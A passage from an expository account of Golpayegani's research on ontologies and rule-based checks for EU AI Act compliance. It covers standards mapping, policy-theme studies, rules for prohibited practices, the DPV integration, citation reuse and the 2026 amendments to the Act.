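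Besides these tools for describing AI systems, Golpayegani worked with Julio Hernandez, a colleague at ADAPT, on a way to describe the rules for them. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 needs to know which of the Act's requirements it has met by doing so. In *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024) break the text of the Act and of such standards into small pieces and link them in a knowledge graph.

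They first extract the terms that each document defines. Then they split its clauses into single requirements, each with a named actor, activity or object. If a requirement uses a word that the document never defines, they mark the word as a candidate for a definition from elsewhere. The links between the documents can then reveal gaps and partial matches. For example, the Act may require a provider to do something ("shall") that a standard only recommends ("should"), so a company could follow the standard and still break the law.

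Hernandez and colleagues also give an example that shows why such a mapping between clauses cannot determine how many errors are acceptable. If a speech recognition system misunderstands people with certain accents, the acceptable level of risk may differ between ambulance dispatch and assessing primary school pupils, but general AI standards apply to both in the same terms.

### The thesis's answer

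Golpayegani's thesis entered Trinity's repository on 9 January 2025. In it, she asks how far Semantic Web technologies can ease compliance and concludes that they offer "promising solutions". She supports this by showing, for each task, a tool that works on at least one example.

This is good evidence that the technologies can do these tasks, but it gives little indication of how much they help. She also concludes that the approach reduces the effort needed to comply, although she did not measure how long the work takes with and without her tools, or compare them with an ordinary database. She acknowledges that her approach is only one option and that later research may find others.

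Golpayegani acknowledges other limits in the thesis. She analysed Annex IV in the Commission's 2021 proposal, then checked the final text and found few changes. She leaves tasks such as full compliance checks and deployers' fundamental rights assessments to future research. Those assessments overlap with the provider's risk records, so she expects that others could extend her tools to cover them. She also suggests that large language models could help keep VAIR up to date, but warns that they may invent entries and that people may accept their output too readily.

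The lack of real cases limits the tests of these tools as much as those of AIRO and VAIR, and the wait for such cases has since grown longer. Spicer (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* that, under a provisional agreement EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, providers of Annex III systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

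## 2025 to 2026: prohibited systems, reuse by others and a changing law

Golpayegani stayed at the ADAPT Centre after her doctorate, and much of her research since then has dealt with policy documents rather than individual AI systems. The ADAPT Centre says she also took part in drafting the AI Office's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but does not specify her role. The code is for makers of large models and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

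### What counts as successful AI

Her postdoctoral work is part of FORSEE, an EU research project on what counts as success in AI. People usually judge AI by its accuracy, efficiency and contribution to growth. FORSEE aims to add AI's effects on society and the environment to these criteria, according to CORDIS's *Redefining the Concept of AI Success*. Golpayegani is the first author of a 2026 project report, *Evolution of Supranational Institutional Success Criteria in Post-2018 AI Guidelines*. Two conference papers by largely the same team address the same question.

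The earlier paper, *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025), compared eight EU documents. A legal researcher read two of them, the AI Act and the 2019 ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, and tagged passages by theme. BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings, then sorted the text of all eight documents into 227 clusters. About 14 per cent of the clusters were too incoherent to interpret. The team labelled the rest by hand and ended up with 100 themes.

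The documents from before the Act deal mostly with ethics, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Those from 2024 and 2025 deal more with enforcement, documentation and the division of duties between the firms that build a system and those that use it. They give less attention to the environment and the future of work.

Part of this shift probably comes from the choice of documents. The four early ones are advice from an expert group, while the later ones are a law, two sets of guidelines for applying it and a code of practice. A law naturally contains more about enforcement than an ethics guideline. The decline of environmental themes is more interesting, since lawmakers could have written environmental duties into the Act. Golpayegani had helped draft one of the eight documents, the code of practice.

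In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 13 documents, including texts from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. They found 157 concepts and grouped them into ten themes, according to who should deal with each matter. They assigned testing, for instance, to individual organisations, certification to bodies that oversee a sector, and the protection of workers' rights to society as a whole.

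They also found that institutions use the same terms, such as "trustworthy AI", for different values. They therefore recommend, among other things, shared formal vocabularies, the kind of thing Golpayegani builds. The link between these themes and "success" is weaker, because the team inferred the criteria from concepts that recur in the documents, and a concept can recur for other reasons. For example, their list includes "computing resources", but few people would judge an AI system's success by how many it has.

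### Learning from enforcement

Golpayegani also co-wrote a paper with three others on how authorities should deal with the Act's many open questions. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) argues that the Act should at first serve as a framework for learning which technical and legal measures work.

They see two main sources of uncertainty. First, the Act extends product safety law to fundamental rights, and it is often unclear whether a person can rely on those rights against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice has considered this for only four provisions of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It found that people can rely on three of them, including the right to non-discrimination, but not on the workers' right to information and consultation. Second, the Act sets general requirements for AI, while the authorities that enforce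 product law each deal with their own sector. In Ireland alone, Lewis and his co-authors counted ten agencies and departments for product safety and nine bodies for fundamental rights.

The paper classifies opportunities for learning by the type of AI system, the protection at stake and the kind of activity, from staff training to revising the law. If an Irish authority discovered that Proctify raised too many false alarms for students who wear glasses, authorities in other countries, a standards committee or the Commission could use that result, but only if they could find it. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend publishing such results in open, machine-readable formats, with controlled access to confidential ones.

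The case for sharing findings is convincing. The paper also calls Semantic Web standards the best way to share them, citing the EU's open data portal and its public procurement vocabulary as precedents. These show that EU institutions can run such systems. But the map only identifies who might need information from whom, so it gives no reason to prefer one format over another.

### Rules for prohibited systems

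Golpayegani's five-concept test covered high-risk systems, but Article 5 of the Act bans some practices altogether. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking one can bring a firm a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Golpayegani returned to her method with Pandit and Lewis in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, presented at a workshop in Vienna in September 2025. They looked for the smallest set of concepts that could tell these bans apart.

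Of the five earlier concepts, they kept domain, purpose, capability and AI subject, but dropped the deployer because whether a practice was prohibited never depended on who deployed it. Social scoring, for example, is illegal for both banks and ministries. The ban on live facial recognition in public places concerns law enforcement, but the system's purpose already captures that.

They then added the data a system processes, the place where people use it, and the harmful risk it causes. The place matters for emotion recognition, which the Act bans only in workplaces and education. Proctify, for example, classifies behaviour, but it would move from high-risk to prohibited if its provider added a feature that looked for shame in students' faces as a sign of cheating.

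The harmful risk has four parts of its own, namely the direct consequence of using the system, the impact, the severity of that impact and the people who suffer it. Three of the bans depend on it:

- point (a), on manipulative or deceptive techniques
- point (b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- point (c), on social scoring

A description of the software is not enough to establish whether any of these prohibitions applies. Deceptive techniques, for instance, fall under point (a) only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so somebody has to assess the risks before applying the rule.

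Under points (a) and (b), distorting behaviour can be a system's objective or its effect. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis always record it as a consequence, because providers rarely if ever declare that they want to impair anyone's decisions, and such effects often become apparent only after a system is in use. This is practical, but it means that an internal memo revealing such an aim would not count in the test.

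### A chatbot that impersonates a friend

Their worked example, taken from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, is a chatbot that pretends to be a friend of the person it is talking to and tricks them into sending money. The table shows the main entries in its record and what the rule for point (a) requires.

| Concept | Entry for the chatbot | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
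| Capability | Impersonation | A deceptive technique |
| AI subject | The chatbot's user | A person or group |
| Consequence | The victim is tricked into transferring money | Impaired decision-making |
| Impact | Financial loss | Harm |
| Severity | Extremely high | Extremely high |
| Who suffers it | The chatbot's user | A person or group |

The record also labels impersonation as a deceptive technique, the transfer as impaired decision-making and the loss as harm. Every entry matches, so the program reports that the chatbot is prohibited.

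The program only compares labels. Whoever wrote the record had already decided that the chatbot impaired the victim's decision and that the harm was extremely severe, both points a court would have to settle. They are easy to judge in this case, but a scammer is unlikely to record the answers.

The difficult cases involve legitimate companies. Suppose a shop's chatbot talks to lonely customers like an old friend and persuades some of them to spend €400 they can't afford. One compliance officer may see this as advertising and another as impaired decision-making, and the result each gets will depend on which judgement they enter.

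The severity level causes a further problem. The Act requires "significant harm", but the printed rule accepts only "extremely high severity". If the officer enters a lower level, the shop's chatbot passes, even though a court might well consider the loss significant. Treating only extremely severe harm as significant is a rather lenient legal judgement.

They wrote the rule in both SHACL and N3. N3 is easier to read because it states rules in an "if-then" form. As printed, the SHACL version has the same weaknesses as the Annex III rule. It counts an empty field as a match, and it lets the scam chatbot pass if there is an extra entry, such as a second risk with a harmless consequence. The N3 version avoids both because it checks for at least one matching risk.

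Golpayegani and colleagues write that their framework "does not substitute legal advice" and that the entries on risk need both legal interpretation and technical analysis. They also want lawyers and policymakers to check their reading of Article 5, which Golpayegani annotated herself and then discussed with her co-authors.

That is a fair account of the tool's limits, but it leaves little to automate in points (a) to (c). There, the record helps mainly by breaking a long clause into separate entries, so a lawyer can dispute the severity rating without rejecting everything else. The tool can do more for bans that depend on plainer facts, such as whether a system infers emotions in a workplace.

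Four of the eight bans also have exceptions, which the rules do not yet cover. Systems that fall under an exception are mostly high-risk, so the authors suggest checking for prohibited practices before running the high-risk test.

### AIRO and VAIR enter the DPV

While Golpayegani was developing AIRO and VAIR, the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) dealt mainly with personal data under the GDPR. The vocabularies overlapped, for example in their terms for data, so she and her co-authors approached the W3C's Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG), which maintains the DPV, about covering AI as well.

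The group agreed and reorganised the DPV into modules. It created new ones for AI and for the AI Act, and added concepts from AIRO and VAIR to the modules on technology and risk. Golpayegani and colleagues say in their 2026 paper on the two ontologies that the group had never before incorporated a major outside vocabulary.

The DPV gained terms for most of what the Act regulates. Its AI Act module has entries for providers, deployers and importers, documents such as the plan for monitoring a system after its sale, and a system's status, such as whether it is available on the EU market. A university that uses Proctify could now describe its students' consent to the webcam recording and the risk of false alarms in the same vocabulary. The group also maintains the DPV continuously, so updating the terms doesn't depend on one researcher.

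Golpayegani and her co-authors treat the group's review as a further test of the ontologies, but it was not very independent. Pandit, who has led much of the published work on the DPV, also co-developed AIRO and VAIR. The three named contributors to the AI Act module are Golpayegani, Pandit and Beatriz Esteves, who had worked with both of them on AIUP.

The release candidate of version 2.1 also contains at least one mistake. It defines a conformity assessment as an assessment of how well a system achieves its intended purpose. In the Act, the term means the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. A CV-screening tool could rank applicants just as its provider intended without meeting those requirements.

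In 2024 Golpayegani also co-wrote a taxonomy of harms with Pandit, Hernandez and 13 others. They based it on the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents, which she had used for HART. It has 9 main categories and 69 subcategories, compared with 5 impacts in VAIR. A provider who doesn't know what to enter as an impact could start with the taxonomy's categories.

### Who has reused her work

In the same 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues examined how other researchers had used the 2022 paper on AIRO and the 2023 paper that introduced VAIR. They searched Google Scholar in July 2026 and found 63 works that cite the AIRO paper and 58 that cite the VAIR paper. They give the total as 121, but ten works cite both, so there are 111 different works. A work can fall into more than one category in the table.

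| Use | AIRO paper | VAIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse of the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Adoption of the development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation of the work | 0 | 2 |
| Planned future use | 3 | 1 |

Many of these works only mention the papers, as is normal for academic citations. Still, 22 works reuse AIRO, a good result for a specialised ontology. They include tools for compliance checking, a vocabulary for documenting bias in data and a doctoral thesis on quality management for AI in medicine. "Reuse" is defined broadly, however, and includes works that only drew on the ontology as a list of concepts to read.

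Golpayegani and her co-authors were measuring their own influence. She used Anthropic's Claude to help summarise the citing works, then checked the results against the originals. The team excluded works of which she was the first author, but not those of her supervisors and other collaborators. This matters for the DPV because only two studies reuse AIRO through it, one by Tytti Rintamäki and Pandit on fundamental rights assessments and another that presents the Eticas taxonomy of AI risks. So far, joining the DPV has brought AIRO very few users beyond Golpayegani's collaborators.

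The best-known users are research teams at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs. Golpayegani and colleagues report that IBM Research reused AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks, and in related work. IBM's taxonomy sorts risks by where they arise, such as in the training data or in a model's output. AIRO has no comparable list in its core, but it supplies the relations that connect a risk to a system and to the risk's consequences and controls, so the two complement each other.

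Nokia Bell Labs mostly reused the five questions for recognising a high-risk system. The lab used them in a series of papers on assessing the impact of AI, and for one of these it consulted AI practitioners and compliance experts about them. This gave the questions more outside scrutiny than they had received in Golpayegani's thesis. In another paper, the lab put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for a language model that analysed harms from AI incidents.

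Neither of these uses requires RDF or SHACL. People can ask the five questions on paper, and a language model can process the definitions as ordinary text. Nokia's interest is therefore good evidence for Golpayegani's analysis of the Act, but it hardly supports her claim that Semantic Web technologies make compliance easier. IBM's reuse supports that claim better because it involves the ontology. The paper presents both cases as a sign that the work is usable in industry. However, both come from research groups, and neither shows that a company has used her tools to document a high-risk system it sells.

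### The amended Act and the first standards

The law changed again in 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union published the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent site about the Act. As provisionally agreed in May, the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. The duties for AI in products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

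The EU also made Article 5 of the Act stricter. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, reports that the amendments add two prohibited practices to the article and that these prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

Harmonised standards are arriving slowly. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In February the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) reported that the draft on quality management had since failed to win enough support from national members and had drawn 1,288 comments.

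CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version in July 2026 as EN 18286. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision on it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it can now be presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the full set of standards was still unpublished in October.

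The new dates do not alter the logic of her Annex III rules, but her Article 5 rules cover only the original eight bans. In 2025 she and her co-authors thought that list was unlikely to change often because amending it takes a full legislative procedure, but lawmakers added two bans within a year. Someone now has to write rules for the two new bans, which will also show whether the concepts she chose are enough for bans she had not seen.

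Golpayegani had based her list of what a provider should record on ISO/IEC standards, but Europe wrote a quality management standard, EN 18286, specifically for the Act. She or others will need to compare it with her list and with the terms in VAIR, and the method she developed with Hernandez for mapping laws to standards suits this task. AICat follows the registration requirements of the Act's 2024 text, so anyone who wants to use it for the EU database should first check its fields against the amended Act.
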